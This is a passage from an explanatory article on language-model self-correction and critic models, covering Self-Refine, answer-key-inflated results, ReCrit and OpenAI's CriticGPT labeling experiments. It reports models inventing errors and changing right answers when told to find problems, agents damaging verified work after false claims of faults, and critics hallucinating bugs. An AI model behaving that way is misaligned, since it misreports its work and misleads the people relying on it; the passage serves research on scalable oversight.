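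The researchers tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points. That average combines different kinds of measurement. GPT-4's largest gain, 49.2 points on dialogue, is the difference between how often evaluators preferred the refined reply (74.6 percent) and how often they preferred the original (25.4 percent). Its gain was smaller but more concrete on a task that asked for faster programs, where the share it successfully sped up rose from 27.3 to 36.0 percent.

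Refinement barely improved math accuracy. GPT-4 rose from 92.9 to 93.1 percent and ChatGPT from 74.8 to 75.0, while GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1. ChatGPT's critique was "everything looks good" for 94 percent of the problems, although about 25 percent of its answers were wrong. Even if the other 6 percent of its critiques were all about wrong answers, it approved at least three-quarters of its wrong answers. The gains rose to more than five points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

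Madaan and colleagues also replaced the specific critiques with generic advice such as "Improve the efficiency of the code," or removed them and asked for another version. When the task was to reverse the sentiment of a text, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. On code, the scores were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8. The researchers read 35 cases from the code and math tasks in which refinement had failed. In 61 percent of them the critique proposed an unsuitable fix, and in 33 percent it put the error in the wrong place. The model misapplied a good critique in only 6 percent of the cases. This fits the summarization result, where critiques helped only after researchers had selected the better ones.

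### How an answer key inflated the gains

Other work from the same period did report large gains in reasoning. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that two of these studies had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model got another try only when its answer was wrong, so it could fix wrong answers but could not change right ones to wrong.

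Huang and colleagues repeated the procedure with the answer key and then without it. Without the key, the model had to decide for itself whether to change its answer. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | Up to two revisions, with answer key | Two revisions, no answer key |
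|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The effect of the answer key is easy to see in a formula. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then:

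accuracy after revision = a + (1 − a)f − ab

Using the answer key sets b, the share of right answers that revision makes wrong, to zero, so accuracy can't fall. Without the key, a model that is usually right can lose much more accuracy than it can gain. GPT-4 got 95.5 percent of the math problems right at first. If it fixed half of its mistakes, it would gain 2.25 points, but changing 2.4 percent of its right answers to wrong ones would erase that gain.

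When an answer key determines which answers get revised, random guessing can raise accuracy almost as much as self-critique. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that replaced each rejected answer with a random untried option would find the right one within two more tries half the time. Starting from GPT-3.5's accuracy of 75.8 percent, it would reach 87.9 percent, close to the 89.7 percent that the model reached by critiquing itself.

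Two of the paper's examples show what happens when a model is told to find problems in its answer. In the first, GPT-3.5 calculates the cost of gift bags for a party, but it allows for absent guests twice and gets $18. On review it notices the error and gives the right answer, $24. In the second, it correctly calculates that a man who eats two yogurts a day will spend $75 on them in 30 days. Told to find problems with this answer, it replies that it made a mistake in calculating the spending. It hallucinated this problem because the instruction implied that there was one to find. More neutral wording did not solve this, as GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 also lost accuracy when told that the answer might be either correct or incorrect.

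Huang and colleagues had a different objection to Self-Refine, about the instructions for one of its tasks. The model had to write text that used all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first instruction did not clearly say that every concept was required. In the critique step, the model was then told to identify the missing ones. In a rerun with those instructions, self-correction raised the share of concepts used from 53.0 to 61.1 percent. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement in the first instruction, the model used 81.8 percent of the concepts on its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1 percent.

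"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" also tested a method in which several copies of a model critique one another's answers. With nine responses per question, the method scored 83.0 percent on GSM8K. Taking the most common of nine independent answers scored higher, at 88.2 percent.

These results are about reasoning, and Huang and colleagues accept that self-correction can improve an answer's style or safety. They argue that models are better at recognizing an inappropriate reply than an error in their own logic, which would explain why revision worked for Anthropic's harmful prompts but not for math. They also recommend giving the model outside information when it is available, such as the error messages from running its code.

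Research from 2026 shows that the title's "cannot" is too strong for current models, though they still risk changing right answers to wrong ones. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that a separate critique step improved refinement in most settings. The effect was largest for a small model, whose score on one set of math problems rose from 55.6 to 58.0 percent. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that whether self-correction helps depends on the task. According to *Room to Reconsider* (2026), it also depends on how much a model may write before it answers again. Even a challenge with no information can help if the model has room to reason.

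*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) compared models with people and found that a model revising its work on objective tasks behaves much as if it were answering from scratch. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) describes an experiment in six kinds of work, including coding, in which AI agents were told that work verified as correct was faulty, and then damaged it.

### Rewarding the change instead of the answer

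The formula suggests a way to train a model to handle criticism, which is to reward it for fixing wrong answers and penalize it for spoiling right ones. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, did this in May 2026. The model answers a science question and then receives a message that disputes the answer, asks it to check, or supports it. The training program chooses the type of message at random, so its tone says nothing about whether the answer is right. The model answers again, a judge marks both answers, and the reward depends on the pair:

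- **Wrong, then right:** +1.0
- **Right, then right:** +0.6
- **Wrong, then wrong:** −0.1
- **Right, then wrong:** −1.0

Ordinary training on correctness scores only the second answer. A model that fixed an error gets the same reward as one that was right both times, and a model that gave up a correct answer gets the same penalty as one that was wrong both times. The small penalty for staying wrong encourages the model to reconsider. When the researchers raised it to 0.4, the model fixed fewer mistakes and changed more right answers to wrong ones.

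Xu and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, and tested them on chemistry, biology and earth science. Average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.15 to 51.49 percent for the smaller model and from 45.40 to 55.59 percent for the larger. The larger model's first answers barely changed, so nearly all of its improvement came from the second attempt. In one case, a model counted three signals in a molecule's spectrum. When asked only to verify its reasoning, it recounted and got the correct answer, five.

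Before training, criticism led the larger model to correct wrong answers on 2.78 percent of all questions and spoil right ones on 2.68 percent, so the two effects almost cancelled out. Rewarding only the final answer raised both figures, to 3.89 and 3.72 percent. Rewarding the change, with further adjustments to the weights, raised corrections to 8.11 percent and cut spoiled answers to 1.68 percent, as the researchers wanted. They then added a second model of the same size that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and gives the final answer. This addition accounts for about a quarter of the total gain. The complete system is much more accurate overall and corrects wrong answers on 13.54 percent of questions, but it spoils right answers on 4.58 percent, more than the untrained model did.

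ReCrit also offers little guidance on writing good critiques. Its messages come from fixed templates and contain no scientific information, so the training involves no critic and improves the model that receives criticism. The method needs questions with known answers because the judge has to mark both attempts.

### Better answers or better judges

McAleese and colleagues distinguish this work from their own. They say self-correction uses extra computation for critiques to improve the model's final answer, while scalable oversight tries to improve a person's ability to judge an answer. They classify Constitutional AI as self-correction. Anthropic described the purpose of Constitutional AI as scaling supervision, but it used critiques to improve the model's replies and AI comparisons to replace judgments that labelers used to make, and neither made labelers more accurate.

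The two goals require different tests. A study of self-correction can compare answers before and after revision, while a study of oversight has to measure people's judgments with and without help. The same critique may help with only one of these goals. A request to check the reasoning prompted ReCrit's models to re-examine their answers, but it would not show a labeler where to look. In the "/safedir" example, a comment about similarly named directories would help a labeler choose the safer function even if the model that wrote the code could not repair it.

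## 2024: how CriticGPT was trained to find bugs

CriticGPT, which OpenAI announced in June 2024, is a GPT-4 model that reads a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, quotes the lines it objects to and comments on each one. McAleese and colleagues had labelers rank critiques written by models and used the rankings in RLHF, rather than training the model to imitate labelers, as had been done in 2022. But labelers can't rank critiques of a program well unless they know what is wrong with it, and the researchers were building a critic because labelers had trouble finding bugs. They therefore had labelers insert bugs into the programs, so that the labelers would know what a critique should catch.

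### Planting a bug

The code came from the questions and answers that OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT. The researchers selected answers in which at least half of the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. The labelers, who belonged to the same pool that rated ChatGPT's answers, reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

In the paper's illustration, a user asks for a function that makes a list of n lists. ChatGPT's answer does the work in one line:

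`return [ [] for _ in range(n) ]`

This creates a new empty list n times and collects the results in an outer list. A labeler changes the line to:

`return [ [] ] * n`

The new line creates only one inner list and refers to it n times, though it looks like a neater way to do the same thing as the original. A quick test with n = 3 wouldn't reveal the difference, because both versions return three empty lists. But in an example from the official Python documentation, adding the number 3 to the first list adds it to all three. The documentation says this "often haunts new Python programmers." A program that used this function to keep a separate list of grades for each student would give every student everyone's grades.

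After planting a bug, the labeler wrote an explanation of it as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's code. The labeler also had to run an existing critic on the altered code three times and check that it missed the bug at least once. If the critic caught the bug every time, the labeler was supposed to think of a trickier bug.

The test is lenient because a bug passes if the critic misses it in at least one of three tries. If the critic has a probability p of catching the bug on each independent try, the bug passes with probability 1 − p³. A bug that the critic catches half the time passes 87.5 percent of the time, and one that it catches 90 percent of the time still passes 27 percent of the time. The researchers didn't strictly enforce the rule, but they found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler. They updated the critic twice during several months of data collection, so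 some bugs were tested against ChatGPT and others against an early version of CriticGPT.

Bugs that a critic catches only sometimes are also useful for the next step, because the labeler is likely to see some critiques that found the bug and some that missed it.

### Ranking the critiques

The labeler who had planted the bug compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one taken from the labeler's own explanation. The labeler rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it included the planted bug, whether it missed any other serious problem, whether it contained a nitpick or a fake problem, and how concise it was. Finally, the labeler rated how good each critique was compared with the others.

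A good critique of the list function quotes `[ [] ] * n` and explains that this creates several references to the same list, so changing one element changes them all. A poor critique quotes the function's name, `n_lists`, and criticizes it for not being very descriptive. That may be fair, but renaming the function would not fix the bug.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of CriticGPT, explains that the same person did both jobs so that they could easily tell when a critique had caught the bug. One drawback was that labelers rated their own critiques more highly than other people did, although they occasionally preferred a model's critique to their own. Labelers had to explain their ratings in writing, and more experienced reviewers checked a random sample of each labeler's tasks, typically about 14 percent.

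Dividing the total length of the training texts by their average length, both given in the paper, yields about 7,300 answers with planted bugs and 5,700 unaltered ones. Models wrote roughly 45,000 critiques of these answers. By this count, 56 percent of the answers had planted bugs, although McAleese and colleagues say the large majority of the training data came from the bug-planting procedure.

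### From rankings to a critic

The researchers next trained a reward model to predict the labelers' overall rankings. Catching the planted bug raised a critique's reward only to the extent that labelers ranked critiques higher for it, because the researchers did not add a separate reward for catching it. OpenAI had told the labelers to favor critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, and avoided nitpicks.

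They then used the reward model's scores to train the critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that makes high-scoring outputs more likely while limiting how much each update can change the model. Researchers also call one part of PPO a "critic", as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, but that part only estimates expected reward and doesn't write critiques.

The researchers copied most of this process from ChatGPT's training because they wanted to know what training on critiques adds. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same saved model. The researchers trained the reward model on all the critique rankings and as much ordinary ChatGPT data as the computing budget allowed.

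However, the finished ChatGPT had received much more fine-tuning than CriticGPT, so comparing the two could understate the value of the critique data. The researchers therefore trained another version of ChatGPT on ordinary data, with an amount of training closer to CriticGPT's. They tested this version and CriticGPT on real mistakes that labelers had already found in ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT had higher precision (a larger share of the problems it reported were real) and higher recall (it reported a larger share of the real problems). The critique data therefore improved the model's ability to find bugs more than a similar amount of ordinary training did.

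### Why a known bug makes ranking easier

One of the paper's samples shows how hard it can be to rank critiques without a known bug. CriticGPT made two criticisms of a short encryption program written by a person. The first was that importing a library under the name "Crypto" risks a clash with an older, insecure library. The second was that the program ignores an authentication tag, so it can't check whether someone has tampered with the message. McAleese and colleagues warn that at least one of CriticGPT's comments describes a nonexistent bug, but they don't say which. A labeler who didn't know the library would have to look up both claims or guess.

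A labeler in this position might prefer the best-written critique or fail to notice a serious bug that every critique missed. Many unaltered answers also contain no serious bug, so ranking critiques of them teaches the reward model little about finding one.

A planted bug gives labelers at least one thing to check that has a clear answer. Labelers agreed more about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick or a made-up problem. They also agreed more about which of two critiques was better when the code had a planted bug. They often disagreed when the code was ordinary ChatGPT output that had received low ratings, which came with no bug description to refer to.

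The more labelers disagree about which critique is better, the less reward the critic gains by finding a bug. Suppose 90 of 100 labelers prefer the critique that found the bug. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two critiques' scores would then differ by about 2.2. If only 60 preferred it, the difference would be about 0.4.

The researchers also trained critics without planted bugs, using only comparisons of critiques of unaltered code. These critics did much worse on both planted bugs and real mistakes. McAleese and colleagues suspect that disagreement among the labelers produced a worse reward model. The result supports their choice of method, but it isn't strong evidence for that explanation. GPT-4 graded the critiques in this test instead of people, and the paper gives no figures for the results. Leaving out the planted bugs also removed more than half of the answers from the training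 data, unless other comparisons replaced them.

Planted bugs would be less useful if the labelers' edits left an obvious trace, since a critic could then learn to spot the edit without understanding the code. To check, the researchers trained classifiers to predict whether a labeler had altered a piece of code. Small models did poorly and larger ones did steadily better, which suggests that the edits left no obvious trace.

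Surprisingly, critics also caught bugs that the classifiers missed. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the planted bug about 54 percent of the time. The 2022 study had examined the opposite problem, flaws that a model could detect but did not mention in its critiques. McAleese and colleagues tentatively concluded that training a classifier is not enough to bring out all of a model's knowledge. If so, a classifier would be an incomplete measure of what critics leave out.

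### Planted bugs and real mistakes

A critic trained on bugs that people planted may learn to look for the wrong things, and McAleese and colleagues found some evidence of this. The trained critic's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on real mistakes, and the critic had learned not to report many types of error that labelers rarely planted.

The planted bugs were more severe on average than ChatGPT's own mistakes and harder for people to find. But the test included only those of ChatGPT's mistakes that a labeler had already caught, so its mistakes in general may be harder to find than this comparison suggests.

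Other kinds of artificial bug can be easier to find than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested twelve models on hardware designs, with a real AI-written bug and an artificial one for each design. In 504 reviews of each kind, the models missed 28 real bugs and 9 artificial ones. The artificial bugs were small changes such as a swapped operator. CriticGPT's labelers had to insert bugs that a critic missed, which should have ruled out many bugs this simple.

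Deliberate bugs may also be less varied. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) had an AI coding agent create bugs in two ways. When the agent was told to plant bugs, most were bookkeeping errors or errors in how a program copies and shares data, like the shared-list bug. When it was asked to add a new feature, and only the attempts that broke existing tests were kept, the accidental bugs were spread more evenly across categories and looked more like those in human-written code. They were also harder to fix. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41.4 percent of them, compared with 54.6 percent of the deliberate bugs. A model planted the deliberate bugs, so the results may not apply to bugs planted by labelers.

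McAleese and colleagues shared Leike's hope that models could plant more natural bugs than people do, but left this to future work. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes one way to do this, by training a model to turn the corrected code from real bug fixes back into the faulty version.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, trained an error-planting model and a critic against each other on math problems. The error-planting model, called the "sneaky generator," changed a correct step in a solution into an incorrect one, and the critic tried to detect the error. To confirm that the new step was harmful, a third model tried to finish the solution several times from each version. The researchers kept a pair only if this model succeeded at least 75 percent of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. The critic got +1 for catching the error and −1 for missing it, and the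 generator got the opposite.

The critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in math solutions, rose from 70.8 to 77.7 percent. Chen and colleagues used human labels to prepare the two models, but no person planted errors or ranked critiques during the contest. This addresses a weakness in CriticGPT's training, which relied on human labelers for both tasks.

### Searching for a longer critique

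Training with PPO made the critic report fewer false problems but also leave out more real ones. The critic could cover real mistakes less comprehensively than the standard ChatGPT. To get fuller critiques, the researchers added Force Sampling Beam Search, a procedure that runs while the critic is writing and does not change the model.

The procedure relies on the format of the critiques, in which each comment follows a quoted passage of code, called a highlight. A program types the characters that open a quotation, and the critic must then quote some code and comment on it. The program samples four continuations and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then removes the end marker from both critiques, opens another quotation in each, and samples four continuations of each. It again keeps the best two, and continues this way for four rounds in total. The first round produces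 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, for a total of 28.

Finally, the program picks one of the 28 critiques, including the shorter ones from early rounds, by finding the highest value of:

reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

The length modifier is a number the researchers set. In the following invented example, raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 changes which of two critiques is selected.

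| Critique | Reward score | Highlights | Total with modifier 0.1 | Total with modifier 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 2 | **2.0** | 2.6 |
| B | 1.2 | 4 | 1.6 | **2.8** |

Critique A's reward score is 0.6 higher than critique B's, but B has two more highlights, so B gets the higher total whenever the modifier is above 0.3. The formula gives B the same bonus whether its extra comments describe serious bugs or criticize a function's name, and only the reward score can penalize useless comments. A higher modifier therefore tends to increase recall and reduce precision.

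The researchers tried four settings, under which CriticGPT averaged two, three, four or five highlights per critique. Most of their results use the setting that averages four. Developers can change the setting without retraining the critic, so they could use short, reliable critiques for one purpose and longer ones for another.

The researchers tried the search on ordinary ChatGPT, using the reward model they had trained on critiques. ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive but did not reach high precision, so the search was not a substitute for training.

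### Thirty times the compute

Larger models also find more bugs, so OpenAI could have improved its critic just by using a larger model. To compare this with training a model to write critiques, researchers trained critics of many sizes, from a tiny fraction of GPT-4's pre-training compute up to the full amount. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers compared these critics with ChatGPT models in the same size range that were only told to write critiques. The critics in this test did not use the search procedure.

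Labelers judged whether each critique included the planted bug. Larger models missed fewer bugs, and the trained critics missed substantially fewer than ChatGPT. The researchers extrapolated ChatGPT's trend beyond the largest model tested and estimated that matching CriticGPT's rate of missed bugs would take about 30 times as much pre-training compute.

The estimate is what Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) call a compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If an improved model trained with compute C performs as well as an ordinary model trained with compute C′, the gain is C′/C. They caution that a gain of 5 on one test does not make an improvement as useful overall as five times the compute, because more pre-training tends to improve many abilities at once. They estimated that the training of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI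 model that also used RLHF, improved instruction following as much as using more than 3,900 times the compute would have, but brought no gain on many other language tests. CriticGPT's figure also applies to only one skill, so it does not mean that CriticGPT was as capable overall as a model with 30 times GPT-4's compute.

Even for finding bugs, the figure applies only to planted ones, the kind CriticGPT trained on. The same critic could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on real mistakes, so a similar estimate based on comprehensiveness for those mistakes might show no gain.

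McAleese and colleagues call their extrapolation naive, and it assumes that ChatGPT's trend would continue well beyond the sizes they tested. A compute-equivalent gain can also depend on the size of the models compared, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), so a gain of 30 for a model the size of GPT-4 could be larger or smaller for its successors.

The estimate shows that specialized training can improve a critic with little computing, but it leaves out the labelers' months of work. It measures how often the critic's text mentions a planted bug, not how often reading that text leads a labeler to rate the answer more accurately.

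## 2024: what CriticGPT did for human reviewers, and what was not tested

A critic that finds many bugs may still be of little use to a labeler who ignores its comments or believes the false ones. McAleese and colleagues therefore had labelers review code with and without CriticGPT, and had other labelers judge the reviews. They also tested whether critiques help labelers pick the correct program from a pair, and whether an answer that a labeler had called flawless gets a different rating when it is reviewed again with a critique. They did not train a model on ratings that labelers gave with the help of critiques.

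### Reviewing code with a draft in hand

The reviewers came from the same pool of experienced Python programmers as the labelers who had planted the bugs. Each reviewer read a programming question and ChatGPT's answer, then wrote a critique. They could run the code, consult reference manuals or decline the task. They declined 4 percent of tasks, usually because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken. The median critique took about fifty minutes.

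The researchers helped reviewers by filling in their responses with CriticGPT's critiques before they started. Reviewers could keep, reword or delete each comment and add new ones. They often kept comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

CriticGPT's full critique of the "/safedir" function shows the kind of decision a reviewer had to make. Besides the problem with similarly named directories, it listed two other issues, that the function opens files only for reading and that its error messages could expose sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues say that the critic overstated how serious these other issues were. A careful reviewer would keep the comment about directories and might delete the other two. The directory comment also needs some editing, because it mentions that an attacker could use a symbolic link, a file that points to another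 location, but the check it recommends would stop only the trick with directory names.

Other labelers then compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who or what had written them. They saw a description of the known bug, answered the same kinds of questions as the labelers who had ranked critiques for training, and never rated their own work. The researchers counted a critique as preferred if it got the higher overall rating, and a tie as half a win for each side. A preference rate of 50 percent means labelers favored neither side on average.

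### Planted bugs

CriticGPT and ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers working alone. Labelers preferred the models' critiques of this code to the human ones more than 80 percent of the time.

The choice of bugs probably didn't favor the models, because labelers had tested the bugs against a critic, but nobody had checked that human reviewers would miss them. CriticGPT had the advantage of training on bugs of the same kind, but ChatGPT beat the reviewers without that training.

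McAleese and colleagues read some of the human critiques to find out why. They thought the main reason was that people working alone made fewer comments. Some reviewers also didn't know the Python libraries in the code, and some bugs were hard to spot. The researchers think people who would outperform the models could surely be found. But the relevant comparison for RLHF is with the people who supply the ratings, and the reviewers were a representative sample of them.

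### ChatGPT's own mistakes

The models' advantage was smaller on mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. The table shows how often labelers preferred the first critique in each pair.

| Critiques compared, on ChatGPT's own mistakes | First one preferred | Reported interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT alone vs. unassisted reviewer | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Reviewer with CriticGPT vs. unassisted reviewer | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
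| CriticGPT alone vs. ChatGPT alone | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

These are 69 percent confidence intervals, which extend about one standard error in each direction. The more common 95 percent intervals would be about twice as wide but still entirely above 50 percent, so the preferences are unlikely to be due to chance. Even so, a rate of 60 percent means labelers preferred the unassisted critique in about two cases out of five.

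Two of the results round to 63 percent and are easy to confuse. The paper's abstract correctly gives this figure for CriticGPT against human reviewers, and OpenAI's announcement correctly gives it for CriticGPT against ChatGPT. The announcement is less careful when it says that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time." This is the 60.4 percent in the table, which measures how often another labeler preferred the assisted critique, not whether assisted reviewers were right more often about whether the code worked.

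One likely reason for the drop from over 80 percent to 63 percent is that an earlier labeler had already caught each of these mistakes. A test on errors that labelers had missed would be closer to the problem CriticGPT was meant to solve, but such errors are hard to collect because nobody has noticed them.

### What the reviewers contributed

Reviewers who used CriticGPT wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than reviewers who worked without it, but their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. They reported fewer hallucinated problems and nitpicks than CriticGPT did alone, though more than unassisted reviewers did.

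This pattern fits the way reviewers used the drafts. They often deleted comments and rarely added them, so they mostly filtered what the critic had found. The early proposals were meant to produce this division of labor, in which the model finds possible flaws and the person checks them.

The critic could not have achieved the same result just by writing less, because shortening its critiques with the search procedure removes true comments as well as false ones. In an invented example, a critic makes four comments on a program, two describing real bugs and two false. Keeping only the two comments with the best scores might leave one of each kind, so half the comments would still be false and the critique would miss a real bug. A reviewer who recognizes and deletes one of the false comments keeps both real bugs, and two of the three remaining comments are true. In the actual experiment on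 ChatGPT's mistakes, assisted reviewers achieved a better combination of comprehensiveness and accuracy than CriticGPT did at any of its four length settings.

Labelers' overall preferences don't show this gain in accuracy, however. They preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to unassisted reviewers' critiques 62.8 percent of the time. For assisted reviewers' critiques, each of which took fifty minutes of a programmer's time, the figure was 60.4 percent, a difference well within the margin of error.

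It is also unclear how much more accurate the reviewers made the critiques. Labelers decided which problems were hallucinated, and they didn't always agree. They also came from the same pool as the reviewers. Suppose CriticGPT makes a true claim about a library that few people in the pool know. A reviewer might delete it as a hallucination, and a labeler might count the deletion as an improvement. Such mistakes can't account for the whole improvement, because many false claims are easy to check by running the code, but they could make the reviewers seem better at removing hallucinations than they were.

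The filter also let some false comments through, since assisted reviewers reported more hallucinated problems than unassisted ones. OpenAI acknowledges that labelers sometimes make mistakes after seeing a hallucinated problem.

### Picking the correct program

In an experiment described in an appendix, McAleese and colleagues directly tested whether critiques help labelers choose between two answers. They used problems similar to those in DeepMind's Code Contests, a collection of competitive programming problems with tests that check whether a program is correct. For each problem, they paired a program that passed the tests with one that failed. Labelers had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and could not run the code. Some saw a model's critique of each program.

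The critiques made no significant difference. Labelers became less accurate as the problems got harder, and the critic couldn't find the bugs it would have helped them to know about.

McAleese and colleagues suspect the cause was that more computation went into generating the programs than into critiquing them. ChatGPT rarely solved the hardest problems, so the researchers had to generate many programs to get one that worked, but the critic got only one attempt at each critique. If a model solves a problem once in 50 attempts, for example, most of its other attempts probably contain a mistake about the problem, and a critic based on a similar model may well make the same mistake.

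The experiment used an early critic without the search procedure, so the finished CriticGPT might have done better. The researchers also didn't study whether giving the critic much more computation would help. Still, this was the paper's most direct test of whether critiques lead labelers to choose the right answer, and the result was negative. The 2022 study of summaries was inconclusive in its comparisons for model-written critiques, so neither study gives good evidence that a model's critiques improve the choices used to train a reward model.

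### Answers that a labeler had called flawless

The most practical test used ChatGPT's real training data. The researchers had CriticGPT critique a large set of answers that one labeler had rated "flawless", without using the search procedure. If a critique reported a problem, another labeler reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24 percent of these reviews, the labeler said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When labelers re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6 percent of the time.

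The 24 percent applies only to "flawless" answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so it does not mean that almost a quarter of all the "flawless" answers had serious problems. The paper doesn't say in what share of the answers CriticGPT reported one. If it did so in half of them, reviewers lowered the ratings of 24 percent of that half, or 12 percent of the whole set. If it did so in a quarter, they lowered the ratings of 6 percent, the same share as if they had reread every answer without critiques, but with only a quarter as many answers to review.

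The comparison with 6 percent therefore combines two possible benefits of a critic, which can select the answers that most need another look and tell the labeler what to look for. To separate these effects, the researchers would have needed to give labelers the selected answers without the critiques. If those labelers had lowered 20 percent of the ratings, nearly all of the benefit would have come from selection, whereas 6 percent would have meant that it came from reading the critiques.

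Some of the lower ratings may also have been mistakes. A labeler may accept a confident objection too readily, and these answers had no planted bug or test suite to check the ratings against. The result is still more relevant to RLHF than a preference for one critique over another, because it shows that critiques changed ratings of the kind used in training.

CriticGPT was also useful for answers that mostly didn't involve code, although it had learned to write critiques only from programs. The researchers could improve the selection further by using the reward model they had built to score critiques. When labelers started with the answers whose critiques scored highest, they were more likely to find a real problem and less likely to see a hallucinated one. Better selection matters because the other 76 percent of reviews took up labelers' time without turning up a problem that substantially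 lowered the rating.

### The comparison between trained models

The purpose of helping labelers is to train a better model. McAleese and colleagues say an ideal test would train one model on ratings from labelers who had critiques and another on ratings from labelers who didn't, then compare the code the two models write. They did not run this test because it was too expensive, and instead assumed that if labelers catch more bugs, their ratings will produce a better model.

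Without such a test, OpenAI also couldn't tell which length setting for CriticGPT's critiques is best for training. To find out, it would have to collect a separate set of ratings and train a separate model for each setting. Comparing the paper's four settings with unassisted labeling would take five rounds of data collection.

McAleese and colleagues say their assumption could be wrong because critics can remove some human biases but may also introduce new ones, and a consistent bias in the ratings could make the trained model worse. CriticGPT's criticism of read-only access can serve as an example. Suppose labelers compare two functions that both keep users inside "/safedir". One opens files only for reading, while the other also allows writing. Without a critic, 100 labelers split evenly. With a critic that criticizes read-only access every time, 20 of the 50 labelers who would have preferred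 that version change their minds. Now 70 of the 100 prefer the function that allows writing, although the user never asked for write access.

This is the same majority that preferred the flawed path check in the original example, and training could amplify its preference in the same way. A critic that helps labelers notice the path bug could also teach the model an unnecessary habit, and the harm from that habit might outweigh the benefit of noticing the bug.

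Research on other kinds of labeling gives this worry some support. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which people checked emission tables that an AI had already annotated, much as CriticGPT's reviewers checked a critique that was already filled in. People with a more favorable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected and were less accurate overall. The AI's mistakes in the first three tables didn't make people noticeably better at correcting the next seven. The task was quite different from reviewing code, and more than half of the participants hadn't answered the survey about their attitudes. But if labelers don't become more careful after seeing a critic make mistakes, the critic's habits are more likely to reach the reward model.

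A later experiment came closer to the missing comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared reward models trained on two sets of human preferences. One set came from people who saw only the conversation and two answers, and the other came from people who also saw notes generated by a language model, which described, for example, how controversial the question was and what a good answer should contain. The preferences collected without notes raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points, and those collected with notes raised it by 1.1.

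The researchers used a different set of examples for each condition. Beforehand, they checked whether the sets were similarly useful for training and found differences of up to 0.6 points. The benefit of the notes, 0.7 points, is barely larger. The notes also weren't critiques, and the experiment compared reward models, not models trained with them. The results suggest that assistance can improve the training signal, but they don't show whether critiques do.

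CriticGPT's results are also limited because the programs were short. The answers in its training data averaged 313 tokens for unaltered code and 396 for code with planted bugs. Reviewers never had to follow a bug through several files, and the researchers did not study mistakes spread over many lines. OpenAI warned that on an extremely complex task, even an expert with a model's help might be unable to judge the answer correctly.

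### Plans to use critics in labeling

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT on June 27, 2024, it said it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT-like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline" and planned to expand that work and put it into practice. The announcement clearly shows that OpenAI meant the critiques to help labelers, but it describes the start of a project, not a system that labelers were already using.

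OpenAI does not appear to have published a later account of how many labelers used critics, for which tasks, or with what effect on its models. In an undated job advertisement, OpenAI says its Human Data Team uses the company's models to improve and streamline data collection. This could include using critics, but it could equally refer to many other tools. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write that CriticGPT "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice," but they are explaining why OpenAI built a different reviewer for engineers, and their remark does not establish whether labelers used a later version of the critic.

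OpenAI's superalignment team wrote the CriticGPT paper. The company had disbanded the team the month before the paper came out, saying that its other research teams would take on the work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reports that OpenAI reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members after the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, announced their departures.

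## 2024 to 2026: critiques turned into rewards

CriticGPT's reward model gave each critique a score with no explanation, as most reward models did at the time. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers built reward models that write a critique before they judge an answer, and trained critics on scores from programs and other models. These critiques serve as an automated training signal, and nobody reads them during training. People still supply some of the data, such as choices between answers and, in three projects from 2026, written reasons for those choices.

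### A reward model that writes before it scores

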